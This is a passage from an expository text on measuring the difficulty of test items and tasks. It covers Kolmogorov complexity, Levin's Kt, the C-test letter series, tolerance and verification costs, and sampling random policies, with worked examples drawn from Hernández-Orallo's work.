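### Kolmogorov complexity

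The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits, $\ell(p)$, of the shortest program $p$ that makes a machine $U$ print it:

$$K_U(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \ell(p)$$

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) uses the string 1010101010101010 as an example. If the machine runs Lisp, the string's complexity is the length of the shortest Lisp program that prints it. A string with a thousand repetitions of "10" needs only a slightly longer program, because just the number of repetitions changes.

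Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves that produces them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the strings.

The value of $K$ depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. Any universal machine (one that can run every possible computation) can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program. For two universal machines $U$ and $V$,

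$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c(U,V)$$

where the constant doesn't depend on $x$. A constant of 500 bits would hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it would swamp the complexity of a short letter series.

A second problem is that no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This program would contain only the procedure for computing $K$ and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits. That is a contradiction, because any program that prints the string must be longer than a million bits. The practical obstacle is that some programs run forever. If a short program has run for a billion steps without printing the series, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

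### Adding the logarithm of time

The C-test uses a variant that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed, which adds the binary logarithm of the number of steps the program takes:

$$Kt_U(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \big\{\ell(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(U,p,x)\big\}$$

Time here means steps of computation, so a faster computer doesn't make a series easier.

Adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length makes the search finite. Suppose a computer has found a 12-bit program that prints a series in 256 steps. Since log₂ 256 = 8, $Kt$ is at most 20. To get a lower value, a 10-bit program has to finish in fewer than 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program in fewer than 32, while programs of 20 bits or more can't do it. The computer can run every remaining program up to its limit and then stop. It always has a program to start from, because every series can be printed by a program that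 lists its letters.

Any penalty that kept growing with time would have the same effect, but *Levin search* gives a further reason to use the logarithm. It runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a share of about $2^{-\ell}$, so if it needs $t$ steps, the whole search takes about $t \cdot 2^{\ell}$ steps to complete it. The logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 t$. $Kt$ is therefore roughly the logarithm of the effort needed to *find* the explanation by Levin search, and each additional point doubles that effort. Hernández-Orallo for this reason considers $Kt$ a much more appropriate measure of difficulty than $K$, and later applied the same idea to policies.

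### Four series in a small language

A toy language is enough to work out some values by hand. It has two registers, x and y, which each hold one letter and start at a. The six instructions are print x, print y, and move either register one letter forward or back (a follows z). Three bits can distinguish six instructions, so each instruction is three bits long. The computer repeats the program from the top until it has printed all the letters shown, and each instruction takes one step.

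| Series | Shortest program | Bits | Steps | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a, a, a, a | print x | 3 | 7 | 5.8 |
| a, d, g, j | print x; x forward three times | 12 | 13 | 15.7 |
| a, a, c, a, e, a, g | print x; print y; x forward twice | 12 | 13 | 15.7 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | print x; print y; x back; y forward twice | 15 | 16 | 19.0 |

Hernández-Orallo asks why the series aaaaaaa seems easier than aacaeag. In this language, the second series is 9.9 points harder, so Levin search would need roughly a thousand times as many steps to explain it. Program length accounts for most of the differences in the table, because all four programs run quickly. A program that ran for a million steps would add 20 points for time alone.

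The language is only illustrative. Its figures are not on the C-test's scale, and it cannot express a rule such as "print the nth letter n times" because it has no instruction for counting. The original C-test used a small universal language modelled on a simple processor. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which revives the test for current AI systems, a computer enumerated programs in that language and took the shortest one it found for each series.

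### Series with more than one good answer

Any letter can continue any series under some rule, so a test needs series for which one rule is clearly the simplest.

*Artificiality's First Exam* gives a, b, b, c, c as an example of a series to reject. If the rule is "the nth letter n times", the next letter is c. If the rule is "one a, then each letter twice", the next letter is d. The programs for these two rules have similar lengths, so neither answer is clearly right, although a sixth letter would distinguish the rules.

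The original C-test excluded such cases in two steps. As Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain, a pattern had to account for every letter of the series without exceptions. The shortest such pattern then had to have no alternative of similar complexity. The 2007 survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* likewise describes the chosen hypothesis as having "significantly lower complexity than the alternatives".

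Published IQ tests rarely explain what makes an answer correct, and their makers may not have checked whether other explanations fit. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*, by Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues, describes a program that has to solve such tests as they are, so it can't reject an ambiguous series. In the series 4, 7, 12, 20, for example, adding the last two numbers and then 1 gives 33 as the next number, while multiplying the last difference by 4 gives 32. Both formulas have a length of 5 in the paper's language. The program breaks ties with a list of preferences, the last of which is for the smaller prediction, so it answers 32. This is a sensible way to guess what an examiner had in mind, but 33 has an equally good explanation, so rejecting the series is fairer if the aim is to measure difficulty.

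### How people did

The C-test gives a solver $\pi$ the same number $N$ of series at each difficulty $h$ up to a maximum $H$. The score adds up the hits:

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\text{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

$\text{Hit}$ is 1 if the solver continues series $x_{i,h}$ correctly and 0 otherwise, so the inner sum is the share of correct answers at one difficulty. The exponent $e$ sets how much more a hard series counts than an easy one. With $e=0$, every difficulty has the same weight.

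Suppose one solver gets 100%, 75%, 50% and 0% of the series right at difficulties 7, 8, 9 and 10, and another gets 75%, 50%, 50% and 50%. With $e=0$, both score 2.25. With $e=1$, the first scores 17.5 and the second 18.75. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, discusses a similar pair and concludes that the choice between them depends on what interests the evaluator.

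An alternative is to weight each problem by $2^{-K}$, so that a problem of complexity 9 counts 32 times as much as one of complexity 14. Legg and Hutter use this weighting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as average performance over all computable environments. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) object in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that an environment of complexity 1 would come up half the time. Sampling equally at each difficulty avoids this.

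The surviving data cover 48 people. Their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a "high correlation" between the participants' C-test results and their scores on a standard IQ test. Hernández-Orallo calls the results preliminary, and neither account gives a correlation coefficient.

The first finding, that success falls with difficulty, is more relevant here because it depends on the difficulty labels being roughly right. A set of letter series would probably correlate with an IQ test even if someone shuffled the labels, because with $e=0$ and equal numbers of series at each level, the labels don't affect the score.

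Hernández-Orallo also writes that the share of correct answers "seems to be very small from difficulty 8 on". This is hard to reconcile with the examples, since the series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 and most adults would continue it without trouble. The graph of the results covers difficulties from 7 to 14, which would be a strange range if people could barely solve items from 8 upwards. The general decline in correct answers is better supported than the exact difficulty at which it begins.

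Few evaluators have adopted such tests. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), Hernández-Orallo called their practical use "very limited". In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter criticise the C-test mainly for being static, because the solver predicts but never acts on anything. Interest has returned as tests calibrated by people have become too easy for AI models. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also bases a test of frontier models on randomness and optimal inference instead of human-centred questions. An examiner who can calculate difficulty can, in principle, produce series harder than any person could solve.

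### Randomness, repetition and the choice of language

Random series would be the hardest if difficulty were measured by program length alone. A string of 30 random letters has no program much shorter than itself, but it also has no pattern to discover. No solver can be expected to continue it, so we learn nothing about a solver who fails.

The C-test's rule about rivals already excludes random series. For these, "print these letters, then a" is about as short as "print these letters, then b", so no continuation stands out. Unlike in the copying game described earlier, the program that generates a letter series is also the explanation the solver has to find, so the problem and its solution have the same complexity.

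A harder case is a series that repeats a block of 12 arbitrary letters. In a language like the C-test's, the program has to store all 12 letters, which takes about 56 bits (12 × log₂ 26), so the series' $Kt$ is far above that of any series in the tables. But a person who notices the repetition only has to look back 12 places and copy the letter. If the examiner hides the earlier letters, the person also has to remember them, but still has no complicated rule to work out.

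In his note on generalising the C-tests, Hernández-Orallo considers the related question of whether a measure of effort should include memory as well as time. He argues that a program never uses more memory than steps, so counting steps is enough unless the evaluator has a special interest in memory. But $Kt$ includes only the logarithm of the steps, so if the number of steps grew in proportion to the letters to be remembered, going from 8 letters to 64 would add only 3 points. His argument also doesn't address the 56 bits, which come from the program's length.

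Strannegård and colleagues use a different language, in which a formula can refer to earlier terms of the series. The repeated block is then $f(n-12)$, "the same as 12 places ago". This formula has a length of 1, and it is a valid description as long as the series shows more than two full blocks. The difficulty drops from the top of the scale to the bottom. That may be too low, because looking back 12 places adds no more to the formula's length than looking back one. Strannegård and colleagues chose this rule because real test items seldom require looking back more than two places.

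The example also shows how much the language matters for short series. When difficulties run from 9 to 14, a constant of 5 points is enough to reverse the order of the easiest and hardest series. Translation programs between real languages are usually much longer than 5 bits. In the toy language above, "print x; x forward; print x" gives a, b, b, c, c, d, but the rival rule, "the nth letter n times", can't be written. An examiner who used this language could therefore miss the ambiguity that led *Artificiality's First Exam* to reject the series.

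For $Kt$, even a constant bound on the difference between two machines requires that they can simulate each other in linear time, according to *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. If one machine takes at most 8 steps for each step of the other, the logarithm of time rises by at most 3. If it takes $t^2$ steps where the other takes $t$, the logarithm doubles, so the gap between the two machines grows with the running time.

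Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that excluding series with rival patterns reduced the dependence on the language but didn't remove it. Strannegård and colleagues instead choose a language that resembles the solver. Their program includes the addition and multiplication tables up to 10 and can't hold an expression longer than eight symbols, a limit meant to represent above-average human working memory. It can work out 8 × 32 but not 32 × 256. On an IQ test they had not used in development, it solved 28 of 38 number series, compared with 9 for the mathematics packages Maple and Mathematica and 12 for WolframAlpha. Lowering the limit to seven symbols reduced the score, while raising it to nine made no difference.

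These results suggest that short formulas in this language are often the ones human examiners intend. They don't show that longer formulas are harder for people, because the comparison counts how many items the program solves and doesn't record which items people fail. The approach is also less independent of human solvers than the C-test, because an evaluator who uses it needs a model of the people who will attempt the items, though not results on each item.

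### The length of a hint

Difficulty can also be defined relative to a solver, as the length of the shortest hint that enables it to solve the item. The solver chosen can follow a chain of reasoning but isn't very inventive, and whatever it can do unaided counts as obvious. For a, a, z, c, y, e, x, a sufficient hint might be "read every other letter". For the repeated block of 12 letters, a solver that notices repetitions needs no hint, so the difficulty is zero.

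This is close to conditional Kolmogorov complexity, in which the program is given some information and only the additional bits count. Here the given information is everything the solver knows. A competition problem that depends on one theorem might require a long hint for a solver who has never seen the theorem, but only a few words for one who has.

The shortest hint is hard to find because there are far too many possible hints to try. A hint that works shows only that the difficulty is no greater than the hint's length. A more basic flaw is that the shortest hint may be the answer itself. There are 26 letters, so the answer to any letter series takes at most 4.7 bits to state, and no series could have a difficulty above 4.7 bits. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is one bit. To avoid this, the evaluator could forbid hints that reveal the answer, or require the solver to continue the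 series for 50 letters. The measure works better for items with long solutions, such as proofs and programs, where a good hint is much shorter than the solution.

### Capability and generality

Once every item has a difficulty, an evaluator can plot a solver's share of correct answers, $\psi(h)$, against difficulty $h$. In 2021, researchers defined two figures from this curve. *Capability* is the area under it:

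$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

*Generality* is high if the solver succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and fails at nearly everything beyond it. Its definition uses the spread $S$, which is zero for a perfect step:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose one solver continues every series up to difficulty 10 and none beyond. Its capability is 10, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. A second solver gets half of the series right at every difficulty up to 20 and none beyond. Its capability is also 10, but its spread is 10 and its generality is 0.1. A third gets 80% right up to difficulty 10 and 20% right from 10 to 20. Its capability is again 10, but its spread is 6.3 and its generality is 0.16. All three would have the same average score over evenly spread difficulties.

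A comparison of the 48 people with 12 artificial systems on 35 letter series shows the difference. Two simple systems that looked only for arithmetic progressions reached capabilities between 11 and 12, which is high for this test, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such a progression but missed easier ones that followed other rules. The people's results fit the $Kt$ scale better, in that their failures were more concentrated among the harder series.

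Unlike ability in item response theory, both figures can describe a single solver without results from anyone else, as long as the difficulties come from the items. But they depend heavily on how the evaluator measures difficulty. In the table of Ana, Ben and the two AI models, Ana fails only E (the arrangements of "Rococo") and model M fails only C (the chocolate problem). If the evaluator spaces the items evenly, giving each item one unit of difficulty, both solvers have a capability of 4.

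If we order the items by failure rate, with B before C to break the tie, Ana fails only the hardest item. Her spread is 0 and her generality infinite, while M has a spread of 2 and a generality of 0.5. If we order them by the number of words in the question instead, C comes last, with ten words, and E second to last, with seven. With the same answers, M is now the perfectly general solver, and Ana has a spread of 1.4 and a generality of 0.7. With unevenly spaced difficulties, such as minutes of human time, the capabilities could also change.

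## Effort needed to find a good enough method: judging which panel has fewer dots

A letter series contains the pattern that the solver has to find, so an examiner can calculate its difficulty from the letters. This doesn't work for many other items, such as choosing which of two panels has fewer dots. If the answer is "left", the shortest program that gives it just prints "left", however alike the panels look. The program needs to be longer only if it has to handle many different pairs. Hernández-Orallo therefore measures the difficulty of a whole task by the effort needed to find a policy that does well enough across its items.

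### Judging by darkness instead of counting

Researchers have tested dolphins, sea lions, pigeons, salamanders and elephants on tasks like this one. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo describes a version for computers. Each panel is a 4 × 4 grid of cells containing 1 to 16 dots, with every number equally likely. If both panels have the same number of dots, the computer replaces the pair. Each dot's diameter is chosen at random, from 0.2 to 1 times the cell's width. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

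A program could recognise the dots and count them. A cruder policy picks random points in each panel, checks how many are black, and chooses the panel that seems lighter.

| Random points per panel | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8675 |
| 50 | 0.8495 |
| 10 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.575 |

Even one point per panel beats guessing, because panels with more dots are usually darker. On average, black covers about 11 percentage points more of the panel with more dots. (By this calculation, one point should score about 0.56. The reported 0.575 may be slightly high by chance.)

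But no number of points makes the policy perfect. Three dots with a diameter of 0.8 cover about one and a half cells, while five dots with a diameter of 0.4 cover about 0.6 of a cell, so the policy would wrongly choose the panel with five. A rough calculation suggests that any policy that only compares darkness can score at most about 0.90.

### Why difficulty needs a tolerance

Whether these policies solve the task depends on the required score. Many animal studies count 80% correct as success. At that threshold, 10 points are too few but 50 are enough. At 70%, 10 points are enough, and at 50%, always choosing left is enough. Similarly, a video game may be easy to play for a minute but hard to finish. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, argues that difficulty makes no sense without such a threshold.

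Let $R(\pi,\mu)$ be the average result of policy $\pi$ on task $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the acceptable policies are

$$A_\epsilon(\mu) = \{\pi : R(\pi,\mu) \ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

Because the threshold applies to the average, an acceptable policy can fail badly on some items. Suppose half the items in a test come from an easy task and half from a hard one. A policy that scores 0.8 on the easy items and 0.4 on the hard ones averages 0.6, which is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.4. The difficulty of the combined test at that tolerance therefore gives little information about the hard task.

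The simplest measure of a task's difficulty is the length in bits, $L(\pi)$, of its shortest acceptable policy:

$$K_\epsilon(\mu) = \min_{\pi \in A_\epsilon(\mu)} L(\pi)$$

This measure ignores running time, so it sometimes selects oddly slow policies. For addition, the shortest policy might be to add 1 repeatedly, which takes hundreds of steps for 234 + 998. For sudoku, it might be to try every way of filling the grid. With 50 empty cells, there are 9⁵⁰ ways, a 48-digit number.

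Hernández-Orallo therefore applies the idea behind Levin's $Kt$ to policies. If $S(\pi,\mu)$ is the average number of steps that a policy takes per trial, then

$$Kt_\epsilon(\mu) = \min_{\pi \in A_\epsilon(\mu)} \big[L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

Trying all 9⁵⁰ grids would add about 158 points, so a cleverer sudoku program has a lower total even if it is 100 bits longer, as long as it runs quickly. Time that a policy spends waiting doesn't count. In a reaction-time task, one policy might check for the signal a million times a second, while another "sleeps" between checks and looks ten times a second. The second policy reacts a little later but takes up to 100,000 times fewer steps, which lowers its total by up to 17 points.

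The table below applies the formula to the dot task. The scores are those reported above, but the lengths and steps are invented. "Always left" is 5 bits long and takes one step, the darkness policy is 60 bits long and takes 10 steps per point, and counting is 150 bits long and takes 2,000 steps.

| Tolerance | Required score | Best of these policies | Bits | Steps | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
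| 0.50 | 0.50 | always left | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | darkness, 1 point per panel | 60 | 20 | 64.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | darkness, 10 points | 60 | 200 | 67.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | darkness, 50 points | 60 | 1,000 | 70.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | counting | 150 | 2,000 | 161.0 |

Difficulty rises slowly as long as the same method works with more points, and jumps when reaching the required score takes a new method. Reporting that the task has a difficulty of 70 would therefore be misleading without stating the tolerance.

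### Levin search

The logarithm in $Kt$ comes from Levin search, which runs all programs at once, with less time for longer ones. An equivalent version works in phases. In phase $i$, the computer runs every program of up to $i$ bits, giving each program of length $L$ at most $2^{i-L}$ steps. If no program succeeds, it starts the next phase, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Suppose a task has two acceptable policies. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 30 bits long and takes 4 steps, for a total of 30 + 2 = 32. In phase 30, the 20-bit policy gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, which is just enough. The 30-bit policy gets one step in phase 30, and would get two in phase 31 and the four it needs in phase 32. The search therefore finds the shorter policy first, although that policy takes 256 times as many steps to run.

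The cost of the search follows from how the programs are coded. If no program is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-L}$ over all programs is at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Phase $i$ then takes at most

$$\sum_{p} 2^{\,i-L(p)} = 2^i \sum_{p} 2^{-L(p)} \le 2^i$$

steps, and phases 1 to $k$ together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$. Finding the 20-bit policy takes at most about 2.1 billion steps, and finding the 30-bit one would take up to 8.6 billion. Up to a factor of about two, the bound on the search is 2 to the power $Kt$, not counting the cost of checking that a policy is acceptable.

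Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, emphasise both the strength and the weakness of this guarantee. The search is slower than running the right program from the start by a factor that is the same for every item, whatever the item's size. But that factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and a 302-digit number for a 1,000-bit program.

### Learning a policy and using it

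The search measures the difficulty of *acquiring* a policy, not of *applying* one that the solver already has. How hard it is to learn addition from examples is a question about acquisition, while asking whether 234 + 998 is harder than 3 + 2 assumes that the solver can already add. Hernández-Orallo notes that evaluators easily confuse the two because they measure performance the same way for both. A dolphin that chooses the right panel may have learned the task during the experiment or already been able to do it.

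For the two policies above, the rankings are opposite. The 20-bit policy is easier to acquire and the 30-bit policy is easier to apply. Computational complexity theory mostly concerns application, for example how the number of steps needed to sort a list grows with its length. In Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the steps needed to find its simplest acceptable policy. (Whether a single item within a task can have a difficulty of its own is the subject of the next section.)

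Searching is only one way to acquire a policy. A teacher who knows the 20-bit policy can pass it on in 20 bits, while a solver searching alone may need two billion steps to find it. Difficulty in Hernández-Orallo's sense therefore applies to a solver without a teacher. Evolution and cultural trial and error also count as searches.

Adding running time also affects the curves of success against difficulty that the previous section used to define capability. If difficulty is length alone, an agent with a 500-bit program can't solve any task with a difficulty above 500, because its own program would be an acceptable policy of 500 bits. $Kt$ removes this limit. Hernández-Orallo explains in his note on generalising the C-tests that a very short policy may solve an extremely difficult task by taking an enormous number of steps. The agent's curve may therefore never reach zero, and the area under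 it could be infinite. Limiting the number of steps in the test would prevent this.

### Trials, memory and rewards

An agent that remembers earlier trials can sometimes use a much simpler policy. In one task in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, the agent has to output a long text that is the same on every trial, and it sees the correct text after each attempt. If the agent has only one trial, or loses its memory between trials, its program must contain the text in some compressed form. The difficulty is then at least 10,000 for a text that compresses to 10,000 bits. With memory and several trials, a short program that copies the text from the previous trial is enough.

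The copying policy still fails on the first trial. Over $\nu$ trials it averages $1 - 1/\nu$, so it is acceptable only if $\nu$ is at least $1/\epsilon$. At a tolerance of 0.1, once there are ten trials, the difficulty falls from over 10,000 to the length of a short copying program plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. At zero tolerance, the policy is not acceptable for any finite number of trials.

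If the text is only a few letters long, memory doesn't help, because a program that contains the letters is shorter than one that can remember and copy. Memory also makes no difference in the imitation task, where the agent sees a new random symbol on each trial and has to repeat it. Each trial provides the information the agent needs, so the policy "copy what you see" works from the first trial.

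Rewards during a trial can simplify a task even more. Suppose the agent has to find a hidden sequence of 20 left or right moves. If it gets a reward after each correct move, it needs at most 40 attempts. To find the same sequence when it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, it may have to try all 2²⁰ sequences, about a million.

Unlimited trials would make the measure nearly useless. Consider a program that tries all possible policies and then uses the best one. Its search may take a huge number of steps, but $S$ is an average over all trials, so the search adds less to $S$ as the number of trials grows. Suppose the program is 40 bits long, takes 2³⁰ steps to search, and then needs 1,000 steps per trial. Over 1,000 trials, it averages about 1.07 million steps, which gives a $Kt$ of 60. Over a billion trials, it averages about 1,000 steps, and $Kt$ is 50. If the tolerance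 allows for the trials lost to searching, a task with a 200-bit solution then has a difficulty of at most 50. With enough trials, the same program would limit the difficulty of many other tasks to a similar value. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses a finite number of trials, and later bases that number on the effort needed for verification.

### The cost of checking a policy

A policy for the dot task gets some pairs right and others wrong, so one trial doesn't show whether it is acceptable. Assuming that the best possible average is 1, the number of trials needed to check it is roughly

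$$B(\pi,\mu) = \frac{z^2\,\text{Var}(\pi,\mu)}{\big(R(\pi,\mu)-(1-\epsilon)\big)^2}$$

where $\text{Var}$ is the variance of the policy's results and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A policy needs more trials if its results vary more or if its average is closer to the threshold. Difficulty then becomes the minimum of $L + \log_2 S + \log_2 B$.

This changes which darkness policy is best. When the required score is 0.80, the 50-point policy exceeds it by 0.0495 and needs about 200 trials to verify. The 100-point policy exceeds it by 0.0675 and needs about 97. Each trial involves two panels, so verification takes about 20,000 points for the first policy and 19,400 for the second. The 100-point policy uses twice as many points per trial but is no harder to find, because its higher score takes fewer trials to confirm.

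Hernández-Orallo gives an example with a larger effect. A 10-bit policy takes 200 steps per trial and has to average at least 0.5. If it scores 1 every time, it needs 4 trials and the difficulty is 19.6, but if it scores 0.51 every time, it needs 93 trials and the difficulty is 24.2. Even constant results need several trials because the procedure starts with two made-up results, 0 and 1, so that it doesn't stop too soon. Some of the published counts don't match the formula. For a policy that scores 0 or 1 at random, with a required average of 0.45, the formula gives 384 trials and the paper gives 97. This matters little for hard tasks, because a factor of four adds only two points to the difficulty.

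A search that tests many policies will accept some bad ones by luck. If a million bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, about 50,000 will pass. Hernández-Orallo suggests running about 30 extra trials whenever a policy passes, but acknowledges that an exact stopping rule would be very hard to find.

The verification term can also make a trivial task look hard. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 or 0.6 at random, whatever the agent does. Every policy averages 0.3, so any policy meets a required average of 0.29999999. But the formula gives more than 10¹⁵ trials to verify this, which adds over 50 points to the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo defends the added difficulty on the grounds that a searcher doesn't know that all policies are equally good. That is reasonable for a searcher who needs proof, but a solver who picked any policy at random would succeed at once.

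### Counting the simple policies that do well

The measures so far depend on a single best policy. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013), Hernández-Orallo instead tested a large sample of policies and judged an environment easy if many simple ones did well.

The environments were cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule. Each row had 21 cells, with its ends joined to form a circle, and started as alternating zeros and ones. At every step, the rule set each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The study used four of the 256 possible rules, numbered 184, 110, 122 and 164. An agent sat on one cell and could see that cell and its neighbours. At each step it could stay or move one cell left or right, and could keep, flip, clear or fill a cell. Its reward increased with the number of ones around it, and nearer cells counted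 more. A trial lasted 300 steps.

Hernández-Orallo designed a small language of six instructions for writing the policies. Two move backwards and forwards through the agent's memory of what it has seen. The other four change the agent's choice of movement or of what to do to the cell, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that depends on a remembered value. For example, a program of four instructions can make the agent walk to the right and write a one at every step. The language has no loops, so every program ends.

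The main sample had 1,900 random programs of 1 to 20 instructions. Hernández-Orallo removed redundant instructions where he could, and used each program's compressed length to estimate its Kolmogorov complexity. The programs' scores varied widely and, under rule 184, formed several clusters. He also tested 100 agents that acted at random, but their scores were so close together that they give little information about which policies work.

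The complexity of the simplest top-scoring policy was unreliable. For rule 110, it was 3 when every policy started with a fresh row and 7 when each policy started with the row left by the previous one. Increasing the sample from 1,900 to 9,500 programs raised it from 7 to 15, because the larger sample contained a better but more complex policy.

His alternative defines difficulty as the binary logarithm of the number of policies one has to draw for a 50% chance of finding a good one. Simple policies are more likely to be drawn, with a probability proportional to $2^{-K(\pi)}$. A policy counts as good if its score is within a set tolerance of the best in the sample. The tolerance is a share of the distance between the average score and the best. The results below are for policies that each started with the previous one's row.

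| Rule | No tolerance, 1,900 programs | No tolerance, 9,500 | 25% tolerance, 1,900 | 25% tolerance, 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |

In the smaller sample, finding the best policy for rule 110 takes about 480 draws, while finding one within 25% takes about nine. This large difference doesn't appear in the larger sample, where finding a policy within 25% takes about 470 draws. Rule 110 goes from the easiest of the four environments at that tolerance to the second hardest.

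This happened because the best score for rule 110 rose from 0.74 to 0.81, which raised the score needed at 25% tolerance from about 0.70 to about 0.75. The best policy in the smaller sample would have fallen short of the new requirement. Hernández-Orallo describes these measures as more robust than the complexity of the single best policy, and they are quite stable for rules 184 and 122. For rule 110, a fixed required score would have been safer than one that depends on the best policy found so far.

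The study also compared these difficulties with how complex the automata's patterns look. Earlier research had ranked the patterns from simplest to most complex as 164, 184, 122 and 110. With no tolerance, the order from easiest to hardest was 184, 122, 164 and 110 in both samples. Four environments are too few for a meaningful correlation, but difficulty and pattern complexity can differ. Rule 164 produces the simplest patterns yet is one of the harder environments, partly because a bad policy can remove so many ones from the row that it is hard for later policies to recover.

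### A population of short programs

Drawing policies at random and counting successes is much like testing a group of solvers, except that the group consists of all possible programs, weighted towards short ones, instead of people or existing AI models. An item's or task's failure rate in this population is a population-based difficulty, though one can define it without testing any actual solver.

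The difficulty is closely related to the length of the shortest acceptable policy. If the only acceptable policy is 10 bits long, and each policy of length $L$ has a weight of $2^{-L}$, about one solver in 1,024 succeeds, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, the length of the policy. Hernández-Orallo proves more generally that the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding the best policy is at most about 2 to the power of that policy's complexity.

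The two measures can still differ when many policies work. Suppose a task's shortest acceptable policies are 20 bits long, and there are 1,024 of them. Their combined weight is 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, so again one solver in 1,024 succeeds. The task's difficulty is 20 when measured by its shortest policy, but its failure rate is the same as that of the task with a single 10-bit solution. The failure rate seems the better guide when any acceptable policy will do. It also changes less when someone discovers one unusual program, but it is harder to calculate because it depends on every acceptable policy.

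### Objections to measuring difficulty by blind search

No general procedure can find the shortest acceptable policy, for the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Any policy that an evaluator finds gives only an upper limit on the difficulty. Including running time in the measure makes a search possible in principle, but establishing that a task has a difficulty of 60 may take about 2⁶⁰ steps, or 37 years at a billion steps per second. For a harder task, the evaluator has to rely on the best policy that anyone has found, and a later discovery can lower the estimate.

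The result also depends on the language, as it does with letter series. In a language with a built-in instruction for counting separate shapes, the counting policy for the dot task might take 20 bits instead of 150, and would then beat the darkness policy at every tolerance below 0.5. The cellular-automaton study depends even more on its language, because six instructions without loops can express only a small part of what an agent might do.

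The most far-reaching objection is that real learners don't search blindly. A person who finds a fairly good policy usually tries to improve it instead of moving to the next program on a list. She may also reject ideas by reasoning, without trying them. Hernández-Orallo accepts this, but points out that there are infinitely many ways to search by gradual improvement, and each would give its own difficulty values. Levin search at least provides a common standard.

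Levin search can also benefit from cleverer methods, because its candidates include programs that learn, and it will reach a learning method that is itself a short program. Each bit of the method's length doubles the search time, a slowdown that Achille and Soatto consider too great in practice. A solver who has already learned useful routines can search much faster, because reusing them lets her describe a new policy in fewer bits. Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up from past data, expressed as a binary logarithm, equals the number of bits of information that the data share with the solution. If past data supply 15 of the 20 bits of a policy, the search can be 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times faster.

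They also define search effort for a language model that reasons step by step, on tasks where a checker can confirm a correct answer. The effort is the number of steps allowed per attempt divided by the chance of success within that limit, with the limit chosen to minimize the result. If a model solves a problem within 500 steps on one attempt in 1,000, it needs about 500,000 steps on average, and the binary logarithm of that is 18.9. If further training raises its success rate to one attempt in ten, the logarithm falls to 12.3. An evaluator can estimate search effort from repeated runs without finding the shortest program, but the estimate describes the problem's difficulty only for one model at one stage of its training.

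## Whether a single item can have a difficulty: two division problems

Most people would say that 1252/626 is harder than 6/3. But if each division is its own task, the length and running time of a policy can't explain why. Both answers are 2, so the shortest and fastest acceptable policy for either task is "print 2". Hernández-Orallo concludes that an item has a difficulty only relative to a task.

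A task with a few items isn't much better, because a program can store every item with its answer and look the answers up. The length of that table depends on the number and length of the items, not on how hard the divisions are. The simplest policy involves division only when there are so many items that a program that divides is shorter than the table. With numbers from 1 to 999, there are 998,001 possible divisions, and the program is far shorter.

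A complexity-based measure takes the minimum over all possible policies, including one that already contains the answer. A failure rate doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator can't choose a solver to suit the item.

### Counting steps, judging by appearance and drawing random programs

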